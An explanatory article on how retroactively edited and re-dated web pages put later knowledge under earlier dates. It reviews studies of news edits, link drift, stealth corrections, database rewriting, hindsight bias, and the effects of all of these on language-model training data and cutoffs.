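# Retroactively edited web pages and the dates in AI training data

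## Which dates a web page carries and how they can mislead

Retroactive editing means changing a web page after its first publication, often after the events it describes are over. Publishers do it constantly and mostly for good reasons, such as adding a death toll to a news story or replacing an old price list in a shop. The new text usually replaces the old at the same address, and the date at the top may not change. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from copies of these pages. Text that seems to predate an event can therefore contain information from after it, and a model can learn a false picture of what people knew at the time.

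### Four kinds of date

The date a reader sees on a web page is the claimed date, the publication or update date that the page gives for itself. It may appear in the visible text ("Posted Feb 4, 2019") or in metadata, the machine-readable labels in the page's code. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for such labels, has the fields datePublished and dateModified. According to its entry for *dateModified*, more than 10 million web domains used that field in July 2026, based on Google's index. The publisher supplies all of these dates, and Google treats them only as evidence. It estimates the date beside a search result from several factors because any one of them can be wrong. *Developing a system for securely time-stamping and visualizing the changes* (2018) notes that nobody can verify a news site's claim that its text is unaltered, since the owner or a hacker can overwrite it.

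The capture date is when an archive or a crawler (a program that follows links and saves what it finds) copied the page. Whoever makes the copy sets this date, so the page's owner cannot change it. It shows that the text existed by then, but not when it was written.

The event date is when the thing described on the page happened. Google asks publishers to keep event dates out of a page's date fields, where they would look like publication dates.

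Each sentence on a page also has a date when it was written. These dates can differ, and the standard fields don't record them. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Memory holes and permanent errors*, a white paper on preserving online news, describes an extreme case. NewsDiffs, a project that logs changes to news stories, recorded 19 versions of The New York Times' first report on the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, between 12:09 p.m. on 14 December 2012 and 10:12 p.m. on 17 December. The newspaper added the number of dead, the identity of the killer and a line placing the attack "among the worst mass killings in United States history". It also dropped the words "those reports could not be immediately confirmed". ProQuest, a database that many libraries use, carries the final text under a dateline of 14 December. Without the dropped warning, a student who reads that copy could easily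 believe that the newspaper knew on the first day what it had pieced together by the fourth.

### Kinds of edit

A correction fixes something that was wrong when it was published, which can be as small as a misspelled name (Concord Monitor, 2025). An update adds something that has changed or come to light since, such as prosecutors dropping the charges in a crime story. In *Correcting the record*, Scolman reports Deborah Dwyer's case for keeping the two separate. Dwyer, who studied accuracy in journalism for a doctorate, observes that journalists try to be accurate when they publish, while audiences expect a story to be accurate when they read it. The same text cannot meet both expectations for long. An editor who updates the story erases the record of what the newsroom knew at publication, unless the old wording survives somewhere.

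A stealth edit is a change made without telling readers. In 2016 The New York Times revised an article on Bernie Sanders, then running for president, making it more sceptical of his prospects and more measured in its praise, and hundreds of readers objected. Publishers also delete passages or whole pages. Politico drew criticism in 2010 for cutting paragraphs about how General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, handled the media. Readers get an error message when a whole page is gone, but no sign that a paragraph is missing.

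Content drift is change over time in what a fixed web address shows. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* gives the harmless example of a 2008 article whose link to a New York City Council member's page now leads to the district's current member. Nobody meant to mislead, but the effect on readers is much the same as that of a stealth edit because, as *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) points out, a person who follows an old link to a working page cannot tell whether its content has changed. Drift can also happen within months. The home page of the IceCube neutrino observatory changed dramatically between archived copies from 8 May and 27 August 2009, and a paper citing it came out on 15 August.

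A hindsight annotation is a later addition that comments on older text in light of what has happened since. Suppose an economist returns in 2021 to a post from 2019 and adds, "This is exactly what the pandemic did to supply chains." The remark is useful if it is dated. Otherwise, readers can distinguish it from the original post only if they know when the pandemic happened, and most annotations do not name such a famous event.

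Backdating gives a page, or text added to it, a claimed date earlier than the time of writing. A publisher who moves a 2005 article to a new site and keeps the 2005 date is not backdating, since the words do come from 2005. In the best-known case, Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, told reporters on 25 May 2020, "Last year I wrote about the possible threat of coronaviruses". His blog post was dated March 2019 and contained a passage on a laboratory accident with the SARS coronavirus. But according to Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited*, that passage was added more than a year later. Copies in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of web pages, place the change between 8 and 15 April 2020, and the site's sitemap, a file that lists its pages for search engines, points to 14 April. The earlier version didn't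 mention coronaviruses, though it linked to an article that discussed them and quoted other parts of that article. Online Journalism Blog (2020) did the same check and found that the earliest archived copy dates from 31 March 2019, about three weeks after the date on the post, so the post does come from 2019 and only the added passage was backdated.

Labelling corrections and dating updates and annotations is ordinary good practice. The Los Angeles Times, for example, adds an "Update" line with the time. Google (2019) tells publishers that a fresh date makes sense after a substantial change, suggests showing both the original and updated dates, and warns them not to "artificially freshen" a story that has barely changed. Freshening makes old text look new, which is a nuisance for searchers. Unlike freshening, backdating can falsely credit someone with foresight, and it is hard to think of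 an honest reason for it.

Stealth edits are harder to judge. Philip Corbett, then the standards editor of The New York Times, told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that the overwhelming majority of readers who arrive at 3 p.m. do not care what the story said at 10 a.m., and that noting every change would be impractical. Margaret Sullivan, a former public editor of the paper who criticized its unmarked changes, conceded that nearly every article would need a note. Her successor, Liz Spayd, compared a substantive unflagged change to a doctor discussing troubling test results with a patient, then mailing out a new interpretation without highlighting what is different. Corbett is probably right about most readers, but he assumes a reader who wants the latest facts. A historian who wants to know what the paper was reporting at 10 a.m. is worse off after every unmarked change, even an improvement,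 and so is anyone who trains a model on the edited text.

A label doesn't fully solve the problem either. In July 2016 the same newspaper published an essay by Michael Eric Dyson that described "an undeclared war against blackness". After a sniper killed five police officers in Dallas, the essay was radically revised, and that phrase was replaced with "racial justice feels elusive". Editors added a brief note that the text had changed, but readers couldn't tell from it which sentences predated the killings.

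### When a fact was true and when someone recorded it

Database researchers ran into this difficulty before the web existed. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) illustrates it with a university's staff records. Merrie, an associate professor, became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the promotion was not entered in the database until 15 December. Merrie's rank on 10 December was therefore full professor in reality but associate professor according to the records as they stood that day. Both answers are correct, and a database needs to store both dates to give them.

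*Proposed Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Clifford and colleagues, 1993), a later glossary from the field, standardized the terms. Valid time is when a fact is true in the world, and transaction time is when the fact is stored in the database. People can revise valid times when they discover mistakes about the past, but transaction times are permanent because the moment an entry was stored cannot change. A database that keeps both is bitemporal, and it can show what was true on a given day as seen from any later day. A database that keeps only valid time has no record of its past errors. Snodgrass and Ahn note that once such a database has the right promotion date, no query can reveal that it held the wrong rank for two weeks.

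Ordinary web pages don't reliably record when a statement was true (valid time) or when it was stored (transaction time). They resemble what Snodgrass and Ahn call a static database, in which every update discards the previous state. A sentence such as "the company is led by its founder" has no valid time attached. A page's claimed date looks like a transaction time, but it behaves more like what Jensen and colleagues call user-defined time, a date such as a birthday that the system stores without interpreting. Anyone with editing rights can change it. Wikipedia is a partial exception because it keeps a public, dated history of each article's revisions.

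### How models learn from crawled text

*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* (Shankar, 2026) divides the usual process of training a language model into three stages. Developers first scrape an enormous amount of general text, largely from the internet, and train the model to predict each next word or fragment of a word. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next fragment more probable. Repeating this over trillions of fragments leaves a great deal of factual knowledge in the parameters. Developers then train the model on smaller amounts of higher-quality text and finally shape it into an assistant. None of these stages gives the facts in the parameters reliable labels for when the page's owner wrote them or when the crawler copied them.

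The closest thing to a date for a whole model is its reported cutoff, when the developer says its training data ends. Developers do not all define the cutoff the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a training data cutoff and a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff", the point up to which the company considers the model's knowledge most complete and dependable. Both are June 2026 for that model. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025, when the training data ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests how far models' financial knowledge extends. Among the models it examines, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026 but an earlier limit, January 2025, for some subjects. The paper lists no official date for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. The European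 Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what developers disclose, and its form has a field for the month and year they last collected data.

A limit of that kind applies to capture dates. It rules out knowledge from after the last crawl, but it does not mean that pages dated years earlier still have their original wording. (For a given source, moreover, the version that a model knows best may be older or newer than the reported cutoff suggests.)

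A misleading date often does no harm, as when someone asks a model for the boiling point of ethanol. Dates matter when the question is who knew what, and when. Investors test a trading strategy by asking how it would have done in an earlier year, and the test is worthless if the model has already learned the results. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' actual quarterly earnings per share from memory. It came within 5 cents or 10% of the right figure 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after that. Dates also matter when judging whether an official ignored a warning or an analyst deserves trust, because both judgments depend on what the person had written before the outcome was known.

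### A forecast that changes after the event

In an invented example, a blogger forecasts in March 2024 that two companies have a 30% chance of completing a merger that year. The merger goes through in November, and six days later the blogger changes the percentage.

| Date | What happens | What the page shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2024 | The blogger posts the forecast | "3 March 2024", 30% |
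| 4 November 2024 | The merger closes | "3 March 2024", 30% |
| 10 November 2024 | The blogger silently edits the number | "3 March 2024", 80% |
| 1 December 2024 | A crawler copies the page | "3 March 2024", 80% |

A reader who arrives in December concludes that the blogger predicted the merger eight months ahead. The edit also improves the blogger's record by any standard measure. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The original forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, nearly twice the 0.25 that a forecaster who knows nothing would get by saying 50%. The edited forecast scores 0.04. If the blog's software updates the dateModified field automatically, a reader who opens the page's code will find 10 November there, but nothing about what changed.

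An archive's usefulness depends on when it made its copies. A single copy from 1 December proves only that the page showed 80% on that day. If a copy from 1 April shows a different number, the two together prove that the number changed at some point in the eight months between, so 80% was not the forecast of 3 March. They don't prove cheating, because the blogger might have raised the estimate in October, before the merger closed, and failed to say so. In the Cummings case, the two copies happened to be a week apart, which was close enough to settle the matter.

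The training set receives the copy of 1 December. If the date line survives processing, the model learns from a document in which somebody gave 80% in March. If it does not, the model learns from a confident forecast with no date. If an earlier crawl captured the 30% version, both may end up in the data, each dated 3 March, and nothing in the text shows which came first. The problem is worst when a developer wants a model that knows nothing after June 2024 and selects documents by their claimed dates. The edited page passes that filter, so the training data includes the outcome of the merger. Selecting by capture date would exclude the page, but it would also exclude every unaltered page from before June that the crawler did not reach until after the cutoff.

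## How often pages are changed or re-dated after publication

The large studies of online editing measure how often a page's text changes, whether the change alters the meaning, and whether the publisher tells readers. They do not count edits like the blogger's, in which somebody improves a forecast after learning the outcome. The best figures are for news. In the fullest comparison, about a quarter of articles changed after publication, and only a few percent of those carried a note explaining the change.

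### News articles

*The Times They Are A-Changin’* (Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues, 2024) compared two copies of news articles to see how many had changed after publication. The study followed 17 English-language news publishers, mostly American and varied in size and political leaning, through their RSS feeds, which announce new articles. A crawler saved each article when it appeared in a feed and again at the end of the collection period. Of the 608,723 articles gathered over nine months in 2022, 166,712 (27.39%) had text that differed between the two copies.

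Publishers vary a great deal, as nine of the 17 show:

| Publisher | Articles that changed | Changed articles with a generic "updated" mark | Changed articles with an explanatory note | Changed paragraphs that no longer follow from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 50% | none found | none found | 16% |
| The Guardian | 50% | 100% | 0.7% | 17% |
| The New York Times | 47% | 39% | 0.7% | 17% |
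| CNN | 45% | 98% | 25% | 18% |
| The Hill | 36% | none found | 3.5% | 40% |
| Daily Mail | 27% | 99.9% | none found | 24% |
| Yahoo News | 25% | none found | 2.5% | 23% |
| Fox News | 16% | none found | 10% | 24% |
| MarketWatch | 8% | 100% | 0.8% | 33% |

Yahoo News and the Daily Mail supplied about 69% of the articles, so the overall rate of 27.39% mostly reflects those two. Counting every publisher equally would raise the rate to about 31%.

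Comparing two copies does not show how many times an article changed. If an editor inserts a wrong casualty figure and removes it before the second visit, the copies match. The method also misses changes made in the minutes before the first visit or the months after the second, and articles from the first month had much longer to change than articles from the last. The true share is therefore probably higher than 27%. Some of the differences may be stray page elements, such as a reporter's contact details, but a check of ten articles per publisher found no systematic problem.

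Studies that check pages more often do catch repeated edits. *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant* (2022), by some of the same researchers, tracked the headlines of about 411,000 articles from major US outlets between March and September 2021. Of these, 7.5%, or roughly 31,000 articles, had at least one headline edit. The researchers collected more than 41,000 pairs of old and new headlines, so some headlines must have changed more than once. Just under half of the changes went beyond spelling and grammar, and 23% of those gave readers drastically different information.

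Spangher, Ren and colleagues (2022) assembled *NewsEdits*, the largest public collection of news article revision histories, with 1.2 million articles in 4.6 million versions. The articles come from more than 22 English- and French-language newspapers and span 2006 to 2021. They average nearly four versions each, although a few running stories with dozens of versions could raise that average. Added or deleted sentences were more likely than unchanged ones to contain new events, quotations and the main points of the story.

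The GDELT Project, which monitors online news in more than 150 languages, has the widest coverage. Since August 2018 it has refetched every article after 24 hours and again after 7 days, so it misses later edits. GDELT's *Our Ever-Changing Ever-Edited Digital News Landscape* gives no overall rate, but it shows one example, a March 2022 Associated Press story about enrolment at the University of California, Berkeley, with 19 edits. The post calls the edits small, and most are, such as "signed" becoming "has signed". But one replaces "block unwanted development" with "block housing and public transit projects", which changes how the story portrays opponents of development, and another deletes an 87-word passage.

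### What publishers tell readers

Tsoukaladelis and colleagues found some sign of an update on 67,449 (40.5%) of the changed articles in their study. Usually this was only a tag beside the date, such as "Updated", which some sites may add automatically. The Guardian shows its "last modified" line only to readers who click on the date. On average, fewer than 5% of changed articles had an editor's note or another explicit correction.

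The 40.5% figure is a poor guide to how open publishers are, because it depends heavily on house style at two of them. The Daily Mail tags nearly every changed article and accounts for almost half of the marked ones. Yahoo News has no such tag and accounts for about three quarters of the unmarked ones. The researchers did not count a new timestamp alone as a notice, reasoning that readers don't remember the old one. They searched for notes by keyword in the first and last paragraphs, so they may have missed some.

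A correction notice may omit the most important edit to an article. In May 2022 The New York Times published an article about Elon Musk's childhood in South Africa, and days later it softened several paragraphs that had been harsh on Musk. The correction it eventually appended covered other changes, such as a misspelled name.

### When an edit changes the meaning

To estimate how many edits alter what an article says, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whether changed paragraphs followed from the originals, using 500 pairs from each publisher. At 13 of the 17 publishers, between 15% and 25% of changed paragraphs did not follow, and the average across publishers was 22.18%. The researchers read 50 pairs per publisher and put GPT-3's accuracy at about 90%.

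A paragraph can fail this test without misleading anyone. In a report on Russian officials moving people out of Kherson, The New York Times corrected "the western side of the Dnipro" to "eastern", so the new sentence contradicts the old one. MarketWatch does badly mainly because prices move. When the researchers graded their own samples by size of change, they rated 14% or fewer of the paragraphs as significantly changed at 15 of the publishers. Those percentages are rough because each sample had only 50 paragraphs. The 22% is a share of changed paragraphs, so multiplying it by 27% does not give the share of articles whose meaning changed.

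They also report that 6.91% of changed paragraphs shifted in tone, for example from negative to neutral. This evidence is weaker because the software that judged tone was right about 80% of the time, and the paper's reviewers pointed out that its errors could account for shifts this small. The reviewers also wanted a clearer account of which edits could confuse readers and how.

Edits after publication can put later information under an earlier date. In March 2022 the Daily Mail published an article before a memorial service for Prince Philip, then added more than 200 paragraphs, including quotations from people at the ceremony. It never labelled the article as a live report. Edits can also erase information that was current at publication. The New York Times removed a paragraph from a guide to rising interest rates about two months after publishing it. The paragraph gave the average mortgage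 rate as of 10 March and a year earlier. The only other change was to the timestamp.

Most edits come within a couple of days of publication, judging by articles that show both a publication time and an update time. Later edits changed the meaning slightly more often, in 22% of sampled paragraphs compared with 18% for earlier edits. These timings rely on the dates publishers claim and miss any edit that did not change the date.

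In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied why news articles are edited. They hired professional journalists to label about 9,200 sentence revisions and trained a model to label the rest of the NewsEdits collection. Among rewritten sentences, about 56% of the labels were for style, 36% for narrative matters such as background and analysis, and 9% for facts. Among added sentences, about 70% of the labels were narrative and 30% factual. Hindsight would most likely enter through added background, such as a line explaining what an event led to. However, the model is least reliable on narrative edits, and none of the labeling scheme's 20 detailed categories covers changed predictions.

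Outside news, many of the changes that software detects are trivial. For *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon fetched the pages that a search engine returned for 8,072 questions, then fetched them again at intervals of up to a week. After filtering out noise, they counted 477 changed pages after an hour, 699 after a day and 1,195 after seven days. Even for questions about settled matters such as history, they estimated that half of the pages would change within 22 days, though they extrapolated this from a single week of data.

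The study detected changes by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a page's text that change if even one character changes. A rotating banner or a view counter is enough to produce a new hash. A small language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 confirmed changes affected whether an answer based on the page was correct. A larger model might have judged some cases differently, but a raw count of changed pages would still overstate the number of changed facts.

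### Pages behind links and papers in journals

Most of the news studies watch pages for months at most, but studies of old links can show what happens over decades. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, the full report behind the Columbia Journalism Review article on hyperlinks, examined the outside links in The New York Times' online articles from 1996 to mid-2019. About 1.6 million of the links led to a specific page rather than a site's front page, and 25% of those no longer worked. The researchers then checked a random sample of 4,500 working links by hand and found that 13% had drifted, so the page no longer contained the information the article had pointed to. The share was 4% for links from 2019 and 25% for links from 2009.

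Together, these rates imply that about 65% of the links still led to what the journalist had meant, and about 10% led to a working page with something else on it. The definition of drift was fairly narrow, so a page could still count as intact if somebody had quietly changed one figure but the subject was the same.

The usual source for court opinions is a 2014 study of links in US Supreme Court opinions and law journals, but accounts of its findings differ. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, nearly half of the links in the Court's opinions led to content that had changed or disappeared. One of the study's authors, quoted in the blog post *the rotting internet*, says that 50% of the Court's links and 75% of those in the Harvard Law Review "no longer worked". Either way, the figure combines dead pages with altered ones, so it does not measure how often pages are edited.

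Scholarly papers have the same problem. Free Government Information, a site about access to public documents, describes a study in which the share of articles with at least one dead web citation rose from under 1% in 1997 to as high as 21% in 2012. Jones and colleagues studied drift in a paper subtitled "Three out of Four URI References Lead to Changed Content" (a URI is a web address). Their figure is far above the 13% for newspaper links, but they counted changed content, while the Harvard reviewers checked only whether the relevant information was still there.

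Journals sometimes change published papers without notice. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, call these changes stealth corrections. In an earlier paper, members of this group documented 131 cases across 10 publishers. According to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification*, they gathered cases that they and other investigators had already noticed. They also searched PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published work, for phrases such as "no erratum". They have since added more cases to their database.

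A collection made in this way shows that stealth corrections happen, but it cannot show how often, because it includes only cases where somebody read or saved the earlier version, spotted the difference and complained in public. René Aquarius, the lead author, says in Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles*, "We don't know how often this happens because it's done secretly".

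### A record of forecasts that changed

Even databases sold as records of the past can change. Stock analysts issue recommendations such as "buy" and "hold", which are in effect forecasts of how a share will perform. Thomson Financial's I/B/E/S database collected these recommendations and converted them to a five-point scale. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven copies of its US recommendations, obtained between 2000 and 2007. Every copy went back to 1993, so any two should have agreed about the years they both covered, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched records differed from one copy to the next.

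Over the whole series, 131,413 records disappeared, 74,214 appeared under past dates, 23,838 lost the analyst's name and 15,828 showed a different recommendation. Most of the disappearances came from clerical errors. Brokerages word their ratings differently, and a table translates each phrase into a number. If a clerk overwrote "market perform" with "mkt. performer", the system could no longer translate the older entries, and they were all missing from the next copy. In September 2001 the database lost all 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" ratings this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers.

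Most of the altered recommendations came from brokers that had adopted a new rating scale and asked Thomson to convert their entire history to match. This makes old and new ratings easier to compare, but the record no longer shows the advice that investors received.

These changes affected which analysts seemed good at picking stocks. Ljungqvist and colleagues ran a standard test that ranks analysts by how well their recommendation changes did over half a year, then measures how far the best fifth outperform the worst fifth in the next half-year. In the copy from July 2002, the gap was 20.5% larger than in a corrected version of the 2007 copy. Three of the six older copies exaggerated the gap by a statistically significant amount. On another measure, the errors made analysts look worse. In the 2004 copy, shares rose by an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with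 3.02% in the corrected version.

Bold recommendations, those at least one notch away from the analysts' average view, were overrepresented among the changed records in every copy, so the changes were not random. These recommendations matter most for judging which analysts saw what others missed. Thomson called the data errors inadvertent, and a vendor has little to gain from them. An archive can therefore misrepresent forecasters' skill even when nobody is trying to improve a reputation.

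To measure how often people on the open web deliberately edit predictions to match what happened, a researcher would have to find the predictions, obtain copies from before and after each outcome, and check whether the edits moved towards the outcome more often than away from it. The general rates of change in news and on linked pages are a poor substitute, because self-serving edits could be rare overall but common in the few places where somebody's reputation is at stake.

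*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) shows that purposeful rewriting can be concentrated in a small share of pages. Editors of the fork, a separately edited copy of Wikipedia, had changed only 1.75% of its more than 1.9 million articles, and some of those changes affected only formatting, references or images. A random sample of a few hundred articles would have contained only a handful of the changed ones. The changed articles had also been more contested on Wikipedia, where their rate of reverted edits before the split was almost twice that of the unchanged articles.

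### Refreshed dates

Dates can change even when the text does not. At some of the publishers that Tsoukaladelis and colleagues followed, most articles carried an "updated" tag whether or not the researchers had detected a change. Some of these articles may have had edits that the researchers filtered out, such as changes in spacing. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), drawing on older studies of the web, states that most updates are minor changes that reset the displayed date but leave the substance the same. This supports the view that refreshed dates are common, but it does not show how many are false, since a page with one corrected typo did change that day.

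Publishers have a reason to refresh dates because search engines often favour recent pages. Fang and colleagues tested whether language models also favour recent pages when they rank search results. For each of 129 queries, a model first ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage, changed nothing else, and asked for a new ranking. The top passage received 1 January 1926, the next 1927, and so on down to 2025 for the last.

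All seven models reordered the list. One passage moved 95 places, but the average movement ranged from about 2 places for GPT-4o to about 5 for the smaller of two Llama 3 models. In a second test, four models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When the researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, the models reversed their choice in 9% to 25% of cases. Larger models were generally less affected by the dates.

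Some of this movement may have causes other than a bias toward newer text. The top passages always received the oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even a random one, would bring newer dates into the top ten. If two passages were nearly tied, a model might also swap them simply because the input had changed. A run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much movement the added line causes by itself. The date gaps were also extreme, and the models are from 2023 and 2024. The experiment provides convincing evidence that a date can influence a ranking, but the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

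Evidence from working products points in the same direction, though more weakly. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared the pages that AI answer engines cite with Google's results and found that the median age of the engines' sources was lower. The comparison covers only pages with a date the researchers could extract, and it relies on that date, so a refreshed page may count as new. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and compared pages within the same website. A page one standard deviation older than average received 5.1% fewer citations, but this result did not pass all of their robustness checks. A comparable improvement in how well a page's best paragraph matched users' questions was associated with 15.5% more citations. Publishers who want citations would apparently do better to answer users' questions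 than to change the date, although Chen and Koudas did not test the effect of changing only the date.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined two existing benchmarks for AI search that mix correct documents with misleading ones. Nearly all of the misleading documents were older than the correct ones, so a model could do well just by choosing the newest. The paper's own benchmark includes old claims under new dates. In one example, a page republished in 2026 repeats that two recording engineers are tied for the most Album of the Year wins, which stopped being true in February 2024.

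All of these incentives encourage people to give pages later dates. A training set limited to pages from before 2020 would lose a 2019 forecast that now has a 2026 date, but it would not gain any knowledge from 2020 or later. None of the incentives encourages people to put new text under an old date, as on the blogger's page, and the ranking experiments do not measure how often people do that.

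## How hindsight enters accounts and predictions

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias can lead a writer to put later knowledge into an account of the past without meaning to deceive. Some people also edit or delete their old predictions once they know the outcome, and their motives are harder to establish.

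### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and were given four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false ending. All the students then estimated, from the information in the passage, how likely each outcome had been.

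Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Believing a false ending had a similar effect, raising the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and about 370 students. In every one, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher chance than those who did not know the ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

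The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point relevance scale, one set of students rated the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 on average if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 if they had heard no outcome. A historian with room for only five of the passage's twelve facts would probably choose different ones depending on the ending, without writing anything false.

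It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning an outcome, since the outcome is itself evidence. Fischhoff accepted this, but in two further experiments he asked students to estimate something the outcome should not affect. In one, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. Reading the outcome still raised its estimated probability by an average of 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the earlier experiment. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome overestimated the probability the other students had given it by an average of 8.7 points.

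People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. A blogger who honestly tried to restore a lost forecast from memory would therefore tend to make it more accurate than the original.

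Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome, and found a substantial effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed, and they may be connected to each other, since both also looked at symptoms of depression. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in elections, medical diagnosis, court cases and sport, so the effect seems fairly secure even if this way of producing it is less dependable.

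Hindsight bias does not require a known outcome. In the doctoral dissertation *I knew it all along*, Ina von der Beck (2018) studied beliefs about Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which vanished in March 2014. Within days, 432 people had estimated the chances of four explanations. A year later, the aircraft was still missing and no new information had emerged about what happened on board. Of the 100 people who took part again, 42 gave their current view, and their average estimate for a technical failure had risen from 20% to 50%. The other 58 tried to recall their original estimates. They had put a technical failure at 21%, but remembered 41%.

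### Causes that fit the ending

According to the theory that von der Beck uses to explain hindsight bias, people who learn of an event look mainly for causes that would lead to it, and they give those causes more weight than facts that pointed to other outcomes. The resulting explanation makes the event seem more likely than it was. When people can't find a satisfying explanation, the bias tends not to appear. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

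Accuracy rules do not catch this kind of distortion. Von der Beck points out that a Wikipedia author can write in neutral language and cite a reliable source for every sentence, yet still produce a one-sided article by not looking for evidence that pointed to a different outcome.

Von der Beck tested this with 176 people, who wrote Wikipedia-style articles about a fictitious dam in Spain. All of them worked from the same eleven short newspaper items, but only some learned that the dam had later collapsed. Three raters, who did not know which writers had learned of the collapse, judged how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Articles by people who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49, compared with 1.92 for the rest. Even the higher average is below the middle of the scale, so the slant was mild, but it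 appeared despite instructions to follow Wikipedia's guidelines. Writing in groups made no significant difference.

### Wikipedia before and after the event

Wikipedia's revision histories let researchers compare what an article contained just before an event with what it contained afterwards. The psychologist Aileen Oeberst and colleagues, including von der Beck, did this for a broad range of events. They found no trace of hindsight bias in most articles, but they did find it in articles about disasters. According to von der Beck, the later versions of these articles presented information in a way that suggested the disaster had been likely and foreseeable, while the earlier versions did not.

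An earthquake and tsunami caused a disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan in March 2011. Eight weeks later, the article about the plant strongly suggested that an accident had been coming, mainly because editors had added information that was known before the disaster but absent from the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Each addition could be accurate and have a source from before 2011. A reader checking for facts that nobody could have known in 2010 would therefore miss the hindsight, which lies in the choice of what to add.

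Articles like this can influence readers who already know what happened. In *Reading about explanations enhances perceptions of inevitability and foreseeability* (2014), Oeberst, von der Beck and Nestler gave German and Vietnamese participants the Fukushima article as it stood either before the disaster or eight weeks after it. Those who read the later version considered the disaster more likely, more inevitable and more foreseeable.

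Von der Beck's dissertation repeats the comparison with 446 people from six countries. Readers of the later version rated the disaster's likelihood about 1.2 points higher on an 11-point scale, and its foreseeability about 0.3 points higher on a 5-point scale. Their sense of its inevitability did not change. In a further study with 144 people, the later version raised Americans' average likelihood rating from 6.7 to 7.8, but did not significantly raise the rating of Vietnamese readers, who used a translation. The later version therefore affects readers' judgments, but not in every group, and the judgments it changes differ between studies.

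Von der Beck ran a cleaner test with 135 people who had not heard of an accident at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station. One group read general information about the station, another also learned of the accident, and a third learned of the accident and then read the Wikipedia article that the researchers had found to be biased. Reading the article made the accident seem 0.62 standard deviations more inevitable than only learning of it did. The article's effects on perceived likelihood and foreseeability were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

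Some of what the researchers count as bias in readers may be learning. Somebody who reads about the risks of a reactor design has a reason to think an accident more likely. No group in the Russian study read an unslanted article about the accident, so the effect of the slant cannot be separated from the effect of knowing more. This makes it hard to judge whether readers reasoned badly, but in either case the later article is a poor guide to what readers could find on Wikipedia before the disaster.

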